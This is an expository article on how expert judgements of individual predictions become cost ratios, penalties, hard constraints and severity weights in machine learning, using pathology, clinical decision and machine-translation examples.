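# Inferring Model Constraints from Expert Feedback on Individual Predictions

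## What a judgement on one prediction can tell a model

Inferring model constraints from expert feedback is a family of machine learning methods. An expert judges individual outputs of a model by correcting a label, marking how bad a mistake is, accepting the output or commenting on it. A developer or an algorithm then uses those judgements to derive a rule that governs every later output. Doctors, translators, lawyers and people who work next to robots can all supply such judgements. In every field, the difficulty is that the expert has judged only a few cases and the rule has to work on all the others.

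Suppose a pathologist checks a program that sorts scanned slides of bowel tissue into normal and abnormal. She finds a tumour on a slide that the program passed as normal, and she says that missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. Evans and Snead (2024) explain in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* that a false alarm takes up a pathologist's time with a second look, while a miss may leave the patient without treatment. They add that developers generally train the neural networks behind such tools as if all errors were equal. Her remark therefore contains information that the program lacks, and the developer has to find a way to include it.

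The program's output for a slide is a prediction. The diagnosis that counts as correct, usually a pathologist's, is the label. Training compares the two over many slides and adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters θ, to make one total as small as possible. That total is the loss, a measure of how bad the model's errors are:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a slide, f(xᵢ; θ) is the prediction, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is the loss on that slide. An ordinary ℓ gives a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight.

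### Weights, limits and penalties

One way to record the pathologist's remark is in a cost matrix, a table that gives the penalty for each combination of prediction and truth. The 20 below is invented because the pathologist gave no number.

| | Truth: normal | Truth: tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: normal | 0 | 20 |
| Prediction: abnormal | 1 | 0 |

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out which decisions follow from such a table. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost. If the chance of a tumour is p, predicting "normal" has an expected cost of 20p and predicting "abnormal" has one of 1 − p, so the program should flag any slide with p of at least 1/21, a little under 5%. Multiplying every entry by ten, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of these decisions. With two classes, the decisions depend on a single number, which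 is the ratio of the two error costs if correct predictions have a cost of zero. The pathologist's remark shows only that this ratio is more than 1, though researchers can sometimes infer its value from a series of expert decisions.

The ratio can also go into training itself, as a weighted loss, in which some cases count more than others:

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

With a weight of 20 on tumour slides and 1 on normal ones, a miss adds as much to the total loss as twenty equally bad false alarms. Elkan derived the formula for choosing such weights, but argued that rebalancing the training cases has little effect for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examined. He recommended training on the data as they are, then applying the misclassification costs to the model's predicted probabilities.

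Perhaps the pathologist meant something stricter. A hard constraint is a condition that the trained model must meet, whatever this costs in accuracy:

minimise L(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ ε

R(θ) could be the share of tumour slides that the program passes as normal, and ε the largest share she will tolerate, say 1 in 100. Setting ε to zero bans misses entirely, but a program can meet that requirement by flagging every slide, which saves nobody any work.

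Between the weight and the limit sits the penalty, or regulariser, a term that makes breaking the condition costly but not impossible:

L(θ) + λR(θ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weighted loss is also a form of penalty. Giving tumour slides a weight of 20, for example, is the same as adding 19 times the loss on those slides to the ordinary loss.

### When a penalty does the work of a limit

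λ acts as a penalty on misses. If it is low, the model with the smallest total has too many misses, and if it is high, that model flags nearly everything. Ideally, at some value in between, the best model has exactly the tolerated share of misses. That value is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, and it is the rate at which the loss would fall if the pathologist relaxed ε a little.

A small example shows how a penalty can replace a rule. Suppose the loss is (x − 3)², which is smallest at x = 3, and the rule is that x may not exceed 1. The best permitted choice is then x = 1. If we replace the rule with a penalty of 4x, the total (x − 3)² + 4x is also smallest at x = 1. A penalty of 2x would move the minimum to x = 2, which breaks the rule, while a penalty of 6x would move it to x = 0, which is stricter than the rule requires and raises the loss from 4 to 9.

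The link is exact here because the problem is convex, which roughly means the curves are bowl-shaped, with no separate dips. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state that if the loss and the constraint function are convex, a multiplier exists and the developer sets λ to its value, then the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised total. If the loss is strictly convex, no other solution does. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) cites standard conditions for a multiplier to exist, such as Slater's, which holds when some model meets the constraint with room to spare.

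Neural networks give non-convex problems, for which the link between limits and penalties can fail completely. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If a penalty of c sin x replaces the limit, the minimum lies at π/2 for every c below 1, and sin x is then twice the limit. For every c above 1, the minimum lies at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but the loss, cos x, is at its highest. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No value of c gives π/6, not even the true multiplier, which is about 0.58.

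That is a toy problem, and the theory for large networks is more encouraging. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that if training could search over all functions, not only those a given network can represent, the gap between the best value of the constrained problem and that of its multiplier version would vanish under mild conditions, even with non-convex losses. A real network leaves some gap, and the limited number of training cases adds to it. But their method keeps adjusting the multipliers during training, so the result does not support picking λ once by hand. The paper also notes that the classical guarantees about new data cover the total of loss plus penalty, so on new slides the total can stay close to its training value while the share of missed tumours rises.

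Picking λ by hand also takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to lose half its parameters, where it took seven training runs to find a coefficient that came within one percentage point of the target. They illustrate an alternative that starts the multiplier at zero, raises it while the model breaks the constraint and lowers it once there is slack. In a test where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%, this method met the target across a broad range of settings, while none of the fixed coefficients they tried did. On the cosine problem, it needed a damped controller to find the answer.

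The choice depends on what the pathologist meant. If she meant that a miss is worse by some degree, a weight or a penalty is a fair translation, and Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. If she will not tolerate misses above a certain rate, the developer should write that limit down as ε. She can understand "at most 1% of tumours missed", and someone can check it next year on new slides, where a limit that held in training may well fail. She can't interpret "λ = 19", and a developer can lower it to 12 during ordinary tuning without anyone noticing that a safety requirement has changed.

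### Where expert feedback can enter

Costs, limits and penalties all change the loss, but a developer has other options. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) classifies the options by the level of the feedback and by what the developer changes. Feedback on observations concerns a few specific cases, as when a radiologist annotates particular X-rays, while feedback on the domain is general, as when she says which region of an X-ray matters. The developer can change the dataset D, the loss L, or the parameter space Θ, which is the set of models considered in training.

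| | Change the dataset | Change the loss | Change the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the domain | Add rotated copies of images, because rotation should not matter | Add a fairness or memory requirement that the expert states | Let the expert edit the coefficients of a simple model |
| Feedback on observations | Relabel, add or reweight cases | Attach error costs to cases, or learn a constraint from judgements on them | Add or drop an input feature |

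The same wish can often go into any of the three columns. Chen and colleagues imagine a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The developer can add or remove cases until the data show that pattern, add a regulariser that penalises models without it, or search only among models that have it. Elkan's advice to leave training unchanged and apply the costs afterwards doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it changes only how people use the model's probabilities.

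The pathologist's remark could belong in either row. She made it about one slide, which suggests the lower row, but she phrased it as a general truth, which suggests the upper one. Chen and colleagues leave that decision to the developer, and it matters because the two rows lead to different kinds of constraint. In the upper row, the developer builds in a stated constraint, a rule that the expert has put into words or numbers. In the lower row, the developer gets an inferred constraint, which someone other than the expert has derived from her judgements.

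In the 2023 journal version, Chen and colleagues observe that feedback may add little to ordinary training if the expert cares only about performance on data just like the training data. This is a useful test of whether feedback is worth the effort. The pathologist's case passes it, because she cares about a difference that a plain error count ignores.

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to turn observations into changes to the loss. In one, the developer collects error costs by asking the expert how bad a mistake on each case would be, then adds a term to the loss that depends on the answers. The pathologist, for example, would go through a stack of slides and write a number on each. She can rate a subset if the full stack would take too long, and every number has a plain meaning. However, the numbers apply only to the slides she has seen, and they affect similar slides only through retraining.

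Constraint elicitation is more ambitious. The developer uses a series of judgements to learn a function R that gives a value for any case, including those nobody has judged, and then adds R to the loss. The form of the constraint may be chosen beforehand, so that the judgements only set its free parameters, or the judgements may have to determine the whole function. Chen and colleagues suggest this approach for a lawyer who reviews a program that predicts reoffending and says, "I have a general sense of what the model should not do." She cannot write the constraint down, but she may be able to answer a series of well-designed questions about pairs of cases, and the developer can build the constraint from her answers.

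Building a constraint from the judgements is the hard part. Constraint elicitation spares the expert from formulating a rule, but Chen and colleagues remark that it requires "more creativity" in combining the individual pieces of feedback. They expect the solutions to differ from domain to domain. There was no general method, so whoever combines the judgements has to invent part of the rule.

### How many rules fit one judgement

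Each judgement has a scope, the set of inputs to which the expert means it to apply. Experts rarely state the scope, so the developer has to guess it, even for the first judgement. The pathologist may have meant only this slide, which had an obvious tumour that no program should miss. She may have meant missed tumours in general, or missed tumours in patients like this one, who is young and has a family history of bowel cancer. Or she may have meant that the program must never miss a tumour. The developer would turn these into, respectively, a weight on one case, a weight on a type of error, a weight on a group of patients, and a limit of zero missed tumours. All four are consistent with her judgement of this slide, but they have different implications for the next one.

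Data from a real program show how much this matters. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the misses of IGUANA, which sorts bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal so that pathologists don't have to review the normal ones. IGUANA missed 220 abnormal slides among 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients at one English hospital trust. One showed a rare type of adenocarcinoma, and 31 showed hyperplastic polyps, which the reviewers considered harmless to miss. In 114 of the 129 cases the team could review in full, the miss would have made no difference to the patient's care, and in one it would have done major harm.

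A program like this has only two outputs, so its cost matrix has a single cell for all misses. A developer who hears "missed tumours are worse" and enters 20 in that cell gives missing a harmless polyp the same weight as missing a cancer. Elkan's framework does allow costs that differ from case to case (in his example of credit-card fraud, approving a bad transaction costs the amount of the transaction), but then somebody has to supply a cost for every slide, and that cost depends on whether the expert considers the slide alone or the patient as a whole. The most common reason a miss did no harm was that the same abnormality showed up in another biopsy from the same patient. When the reviewers judged each missed slide as if it were the only one, the share that would have done some harm rose to 57.1%.

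A ban and a penalty can be just as hard to tell apart. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer constraints from what experts do, and calls the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. In one of its examples, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 points and runs through a certain spot, while a detour around the spot earns 9. The expert always takes the detour. The spot may be forbidden, or it may only carry a penalty of slightly more than 1 point, say 1.5, which brings the short path down to 8.5. Both rules explain the expert's choices, so those choices can't show which rule is right. But the rules lead to different routes if the detour later earns only 8. The detour is still best under the ban, while the short path is best under the penalty.

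In a simplified setting, we can count the groups of cases that a judgement might apply to. Suppose that every case has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is over 60, whether they have had polyps before, and whether the slide is in focus. Suppose also that a rule defines a group by requiring particular values for some of these features, as in "over 60 with earlier polyps". *AutoSlicer* (2022), which describes a method for finding groups of cases on which a model does unusually badly or well, defines groups in much this way. When the pathologist corrects one case, the rule behind her correction either requires the value that this case has or leaves the feature open, for each of the ten features. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, ranging from all cases to only those that match this one in all ten features.

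Now she corrects a second case, which differs from the first in five features. If one rule covers both, it cannot name any of those five, because the two cases have different values for them. It can name only the five features they share, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 candidate groups. Two corrections have removed about 97% of the candidates, but the remaining 32 still range from a rule that names all five shared features, and so covers one in 32 of the possible combinations of features, to a rule that covers everything. The reduction also depends on assuming that one rule covers both cases. If she had a separate reason for each correction, each keeps its own 1,024 candidates, and there are over a million possible pairs of rules.

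Developers usually shorten the list by preferring simple rules. The *AutoSlicer* method lets the user cap the number of features in a group, and a cap of three would reduce the 1,024 candidates to 176. Liu and colleagues describe a similar preference for the smallest set of constraints that still explains the expert's behaviour. This preference is sensible, but nothing the pathologist said supports it. In this setting it also tends towards over-generalisation (applying an inferred constraint outside the scope of the judgement behind it), because a rule that names fewer features covers more patients.

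Collecting more errors does not reliably establish the scope either. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work on programs that search for groups of cases where a model underperforms. These groups can mislead, because the model often does not underperform on the full set of cases that share the same concept. For example, the errors might cluster in slides with a certain kind of inflammation, and a developer might put a heavy weight on that inflammation even though the model handles most such slides well.

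The developer can learn far more by choosing the cases carefully. For each of the five shared features, they can show the pathologist a case that differs from the first in that feature alone and ask whether her correction still applies. Each answer shows whether the rule includes that feature, which halves the list, so five answers reduce the 32 candidates to one. This works only if her rule has this simple form and she answers consistently. If she knows the rule and can put it into words, stating it is quicker.

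## Inferring the costs of missed and false diagnoses

Even if a doctor cannot say how many times worse a missed diagnosis is than a false one, her decisions about which patients to treat limit what that ratio can be. A decision rule uses the ratio to determine whom to treat, so we can apply it in reverse to find which ratios are consistent with her decisions.

### From costs to decisions and back

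Let c_FP be the cost of treating a healthy patient (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of leaving a sick one untreated (a false negative), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The comparison of expected costs from the pathologist's example works for any pair of costs. If a patient's chance of being ill is p, treating is at least as good as not treating when

(1 − p) c_FP ≤ p c_FN, or p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

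With a ratio of 20, this gives the pathologist's threshold of 1/21. In practice, correct decisions also have costs, because even the right treatment has side effects. Elkan accounts for this by replacing the cost of each error with the amount by which it exceeds the cost of the correct decision for the same patient, leaving the rest of the formula unchanged.

Suppose we can see the doctor's decisions but don't know her costs. Her ratio c_FN / c_FP must be at least (1 − p)/p if she treats a patient, and at most that if she declines.

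| Chance of illness | Doctor's decision | Her ratio c_FN / c_FP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Treats | At least 4 |
| 0.1 | Declines | At most 9 |
| 0.9 | Treats | At least 1/9 |

The first two decisions together put the ratio between 4 and 9. The third adds almost no information, because a doctor would decline at p = 0.9 only if they thought a false alarm was more than nine times worse than a miss.

Researchers call this kind of inference inverse decision theory. Earlier work applied it to doctors who decide on treatment from a few test results, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions it needs. They mainly found that we can learn more about people's preferences from uncertain decisions than from clear ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared, so that decision looks the same whatever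 a person's values are. People may well disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

For the mathematics, Laidlaw and Russell scale the costs so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The doctor's threshold is then c itself. Given a sample of her decisions, the researcher picks any value that separates the patients she treated from those she did not. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is within ε of the truth if the number of decisions m satisfies

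m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Here p_c is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if the sample includes no patient just above the threshold or none just below it, which becomes unlikely as the sample grows.

If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, so that p_c is 1, then 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the estimate is 0.15, the true threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the ratio lies between 4 and 9. The first two decisions in the table gave the same range, but those two patients happened to have suitable probabilities, and an observer can't choose which patients to see. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the observer needs 738 decisions.

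High ratios are even harder to infer. An error of 0.05 is too large to distinguish a threshold of 1/21 from nearby values, since it is larger than the threshold itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 369 decisions even when patients are evenly spread, and the ratio could still be between about 16 and 26.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that their formula is optimal up to a constant factor, so no other method can do much better in general. They also prove that if the right decision is always obvious, no method can recover the costs, no matter how many decisions it uses.

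These results rest on the strong assumption that both the researcher and the doctor know every patient's true chance of illness. Laidlaw and Russell admit that the distribution of cases is rarely known in practice. They also assume that the doctor minimises her expected loss, although people often don't. In the basic version, the costs are the same for every patient. Laidlaw and Russell relax this by splitting the decisions into groups, such as patients with and without insurance, and estimating a threshold for each. But someone has to choose the groups, and each group needs its own uncertain cases.

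### Costs and mistaken beliefs

The assumption about the doctor's knowledge matters most. Suppose she treats a patient whose true chance of illness is 0.2, but she believes it is 0.4. We would conclude that her ratio is at least 4, but she only needs a ratio of 1.5 to treat at 0.4, so she may be far less worried about misses than we would infer.

Watching her for longer doesn't solve this. Suppose that she overrates every patient's odds of illness, p/(1 − p), by the same factor k. She treats when

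k · p/(1 − p) ≥ c_FP / c_FN

Multiplying both sides by her cost ratio shows that her decisions depend only on k times the ratio. In the example, k is 8/3 and her ratio is 1.5, so the product is 4. A doctor with accurate beliefs and a ratio of 4 would make the same decisions for every patient. More data would improve our estimate of the product, but would not let us determine how much of it comes from her values and how much from her mistake.

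Laidlaw and Russell can recover the costs for some doctors who make mistakes, if they assume a particular kind of mistake. For example, the doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best possible use of those two readings. If the researcher knows which readings she uses, the same formula holds under a technical condition, with p replaced by a probability based on those readings. If the researcher doesn't know, an extra smoothness condition must also hold, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions.

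Neither version helps with the doctor who overestimates every patient's risk. Her decisions fit a single threshold perfectly, so the researcher couldn't detect her error from them. Assuming only that she is close to optimal doesn't help either. Laidlaw and Russell show that this assumption leaves the costs undetermined even with unlimited data.

If the developer uses the ratio of 4 with accurate probabilities, the program will flag patients at 0.2 and reproduce the doctor's decisions, including the overtreatment that her mistake causes. If the developer used her true ratio of 1.5, the program would flag patients at 0.4, as she would want if she had the right probabilities. The simplest remedy is for the developer to ask her to write down her estimate of p before each decision, then calculate the ratio from those estimates. This works only if she acts on the estimates she writes down.

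### When the expert is after something else

A decision can also be misread if the expert is trying to prevent something that the data don't record. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where a call worker decides whether a social worker should visit the family. The program that supports this decision predicts whether the child will end up in foster care, because that outcome is on record.

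Suppose a call worker sends someone to a family with a 2% chance of a foster placement because she has noticed a danger that the agency can deal with while the child stays at home. The formula would imply that she considers a missed placement at least 49 times worse than a needless visit. But she doesn't consider this visit a false alarm, so the ratio doesn't reflect her values or her beliefs about foster care.

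The recorded outcome also depends on the decision, because a visit may itself make the child safer. And the outcome of an investigation is known only for families that someone investigated, so if workers always dismiss a certain kind of call, no recorded outcomes can show whether they are right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the experts' decisions as labels in some of the cases. They train a model to predict what the call workers will decide, then select the cases where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, for example below 5% or above 95%. Since only one worker handles each call, a confident prediction might reflect the habits of a single person. They therefore calculate how much the prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted for slightly more, and drop cases where the prediction depends on very few workers. The final model learns from the experts' decisions in the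 remaining cases and from the recorded outcomes in all others. This significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the foster-care label did not fully capture.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' method treats agreement among experts as a sign that they are right. They warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing how often the experts' decisions favour different groups, but say this check is not conclusive.

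### Asking the doctor to compare programs

A developer can ask questions instead of watching decisions. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians et al., 2019) proposes metric elicitation, in which a doctor compares two diagnostic programs at a time and says which she prefers. She sees each program's confusion matrix, which shows how many sick and healthy patients it classified correctly and incorrectly, rather than judging individual patients.

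The share of sick patients is the same for both programs, so two numbers are enough to describe each one: the share of all patients it correctly flags (true positives, TP) and the share it correctly clears (true negatives, TN). Each program is then a point on a graph. If 30% of patients are ill, a program that flags everyone is at TP = 0.3 and TN = 0, and one that flags nobody is at TP = 0 and TN = 0.7. A perfect program would be at TP = 0.3 and TN = 0.7, but the available information is usually too poor for that. The points that programs can reach form a convex region, with the two trivial programs at its corners.

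Hiranandani and colleagues suppose in the simplest case that the doctor values a program at

m₁ · TP + m₀ · TN

where m₁ / m₀ is the cost ratio we are looking for. If both weights are positive, her favourite program always lies on the upper edge of the region, because from any point inside it she could have more of both. Every program on that edge works by flagging patients whose estimated chance of illness is above some threshold. So to find her ratio, it is enough to find her favourite point on the edge.

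Her satisfaction rises to a single peak along the edge and then falls. The developer can therefore search for the peak by repeatedly shrinking an interval:

1. Take five evenly spaced thresholds across the interval, starting with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Ask the doctor to compare each program with its neighbour, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the interval around her favourite. If she likes 0.25 best, for example, her ideal threshold lies between 0 and 0.5.
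4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

The 2019 version measures the interval as an angle that represents the ratio of the two weights, but the steps are the same. Getting the interval below 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 questions. Halving the error again takes four more questions, whereas someone who watches decisions would have to see twice as many decisions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can beat this logarithmic rate.

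They also allow for wrong answers. In their model, the doctor may answer incorrectly when the two programs differ in value by less than some amount ε_Ω, but answers correctly otherwise. The error in the recovered weights is then at most

√2 ε + (2/k₀) √(2 k₁ ε_Ω)

where k₀ and k₁ describe how densely patients cluster around the best threshold. More questions shrink the first term but leave the second alone. Because of the square root, the doctor's errors have to become a hundred times smaller for that part of the bound to become ten times smaller. The model also leaves out a doctor who is tired, or who misreads a table and prefers a clearly worse program.

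The 2019 experiments used simulated doctors, whose weights the researchers had set beforehand. On artificial data, the method recovered the eight reported pairs of weights to within 0.01. These results show that the algorithm works as proved when the answers follow a fixed formula.

Metric elicitation handles mistaken beliefs better, because the doctor sees how many patients each program misses, so it doesn't matter whether she would overrate an individual patient's risk. But she has to judge abstract totals. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may choose differently when outcomes are described to them than when they experience them, and give this as a reason to watch real decisions. The totals also treat all misses alike, which would be a poor fit for a program like IGUANA, whose misses ranged from harmless polyps to a cancer.

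### Trying it on people

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues built a website to test whether people can answer such questions. They recruited ten people aged 25 to 28 rather than a group of doctors. Five said they had no knowledge of healthcare, two said they had some and three didn't respond.

The task was breast cancer diagnosis. Ali and colleagues took 699 cases from a public dataset, trained a simple model on half of them and used the other half to produce confusion matrices for different thresholds. Participants first answered practice questions about the charts. They then compared pairs of programs, with the results shown as numbers out of 100 patients, while the search narrowed their threshold to a tolerance of 0.05. Ali and colleagues didn't tell participants when the search had ended, and had them answer 15 more questions about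 random pairs to see whether the recovered weights predicted their answers.

The weights matched between 73% and 100% of the answers, and at least 87% for nine of the ten people. The ratios themselves varied a great deal:

| Participants | Recovered threshold | Implied cost ratio, misses to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | About 31 |
| 6 | 0.125 or 0.141 | 6 to 7 |
| 2 | 0.328 or 0.359 | About 2 |

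For a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, a program built on the first two participants' answers would raise the alarm, while programs built on the other eight participants' answers would not. A developer who asked only one of these people would get a precise-looking ratio, but at least four of the other nine would have given answers that led to a very different one.

Each ratio is also less precise than it looks, because the search divides thresholds evenly but the ratio changes quickly when the threshold is low. An estimated threshold of 0.031 could be anywhere from about 0.016 to 0.047, so the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63. The method is therefore least precise for people who care most about misses, and in medicine their answers may matter most. Searching in equal steps of the ratio's logarithm would work better for them.

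Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the match rates are hard to interpret because the study had no baseline. If one program misses far fewer cancers and raises only a few more false alarms, people with very different ratios will all prefer it. Random pairs may include many such easy cases, so even a rough guess at the ratio could have scored well.

In interviews afterwards, every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing programs was easier than naming a number. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence for the method. It does suggest that the questions are useful, but it also means the recovered ratios could not be checked against a trusted answer. Ali and colleagues recommend that future studies ask for an intuitive guess anyway, as a baseline. Participants also wanted to see the percentage of sick patients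 that each program caught, and a description of what each error would mean for a patient. Without such a description, some of the variation may come from people imagining different consequences. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, describes a similar user study as preliminary, intended mainly to test assumptions and the workflow.

A hospital also cares about what a program costs to run and how fast it is. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extend the method to such features by running a separate search for each one to find how much accuracy the user would trade for it. They tested it only on synthetic data with a simulated user. Recovering the weights with only slight errors took 120 questions with two classes and two extra features, and 200 with three of each. Answering 200 questions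 would be a lot to ask of a busy doctor. The tests also assumed a known curve for the trade-off between accuracy and each feature, which a hospital would first have to estimate.

### Putting the ratio into the model

Once the developer has a ratio, there are two main ways to use it. Suppose that it is 4. The developer can train the model as usual and flag every patient with an estimated p of at least 0.2. Or the developer can keep the usual threshold of 0.5 and change the weights in training. Elkan's formula for this multiplies the weight of the healthy cases by

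p* / (1 − p*) × (1 − p₀) / p₀

where p* is the threshold we want and p₀ is the one the model uses. With p* = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.5, healthy cases get a weight of 1/4, which has the same effect as giving sick cases a weight of 4.

With perfect probabilities, both routes lead to the same decisions. Moving the threshold is simpler, because the doctor can change her mind without retraining the model. But it relies on accurate probabilities near the threshold, which some models don't give. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases well. For such a model, he suggests trying different thresholds on data and choosing the best.

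*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* makes a broader case for weights. If the model can represent the true probabilities, moving the threshold is best given enough data. If it can't, the best model depends on the cost ratio, which ordinary training ignores. For example, a straight line can't fit a curved boundary everywhere, so it helps to weight the training toward the places where a good fit matters most. The paper favors weighted training based on this argument and tests on several real datasets.

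Large neural networks raise the opposite difficulty, because they can often fit every training case. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained several network designs on a range of tasks, with importance weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training. After enough training, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of a network trained without importance weights.

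The reason is that when the network classifies a tumour slide correctly with near certainty, the loss on that slide is close to zero, and multiplying it by twenty leaves it close to zero. Once the network can separate all the sick training cases from all the healthy ones, training can push the whole loss towards zero whatever the weights are. It doesn't have to trade one kind of error for the other, because the network makes neither on the training data. The network will still make errors on new patients, which are the ones the doctor was worried about.

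Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied the theory that Byrd and Lipton's experiments had lacked. Many different networks may fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards particular ones. They analyse how weights affect this tendency and the margin, which is roughly the distance between the cases and the boundary that separates them. Their theory explains why the effect of weights fades, but *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports their further result that, when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect performance on new data through the margin and through the balance between the training data and the population where the model will work. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting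 in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect fades, using artificial two-dimensional data and a standard set of small photographs with unequal class sizes.

A developer can preserve some of the weights' effect by stopping training early or by adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty partly restores the weights' influence, but they call it perplexing that the amount of influence then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. A doctor's ratio of 20 might act like 15 in one training run and like 2 in another, and nobody would notice from the settings alone.

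For a large network, moving the threshold is therefore usually safer. The developer can set it to 1/21 after training and use new patients to check that about one in 21 of those with scores near the threshold is ill.

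## Severity marks on errors in translations and medical answers

The last section covered methods for finding a single ratio between two kinds of error. But a translated sentence can contain several errors of different kinds, some far more serious than others. Translators therefore mark each error and grade its severity, and a fixed table converts the grades into numbers that a developer can add up. Medical researchers have started to do something similar with advice from language models. Experts often supply the grades, but someone else usually sets the number for each grade.

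### How a marked sentence gets its score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for judging translations. A professional translator compares a machine's translation with the original and highlights every stretch of text that contains an error, called an error span. Each span gets a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. The translator doesn't score the sentence as a whole. Its score is the sum of the severity weights of its spans, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, list the weights behind the scores at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly competition between translation systems:

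| Mark | Severity weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (too garbled to mark error by error) | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

In one example, a system writes "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise" when the right translation is "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity". Suppose a translator marks "a story about" as a minor error, which adds 1 point, and "disguise" as a major one, which adds 5. The sentence then scores 6, and a misplaced comma would add 0.1. A second translator who considers both errors minor would give it 2, and a third who considers both major would give it 10. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) explains that researchers then average the translators' scores. The average here is again 6, which hides the fivefold difference between the lowest and highest scores.

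Zhang and colleagues train on such marks without measuring how often two translators give the same error the same severity. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) asked two professional translators to score German translations from 0 to 100. Both ranked the human translation first and the same system last, but the average gap between those two was 16.5 points for one translator and 6.8 for the other. These were overall scores rather than severity marks, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that experts can agree on which of two translations is worse and still disagree about how much worse.

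Researchers choose the weights. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted MQM for large-scale research, fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. The MQM standard recommended 10, which would have given our sentence 11 instead of 6. The study also dropped a "critical" grade above major, because the definition of critical often depends on the context. Other groups keep that grade, including the translation company Unbabel, which uses weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, according to *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022).

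*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared the standard weights of 1, 5 and 10 with other sets by repeatedly drawing two random samples of 5,000 translations and measuring how similar the resulting rankings were. The standard weights gave the most stable rankings, so the study kept them. Stability is useful in a competition, but it can't show that a translator would consider one major error as bad as five minor ones.

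### Training on the marked words

Developers had already used MQM marks to evaluate translation systems and to build programs that score translations. Zhang and colleagues were the first to train a translation system directly on the marked spans. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), relies on the fact that such a system writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on a finished translation raises the probability of every token in it, including the errors. TWA instead gives each error span the loss

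−|w| log(1 − p_span)

where w is the severity weight and p_span is the probability of the whole span, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The loss is close to zero if the system is unlikely to write the span, and grows without limit as p_span approaches 1. The weights are those of MQM, except that a non-translation counts as 5 instead of 25.

Correct text gets the ordinary loss, −log p, up to the first error. Any correct text after that gets no loss, because it continues a sentence that the system should no longer write.

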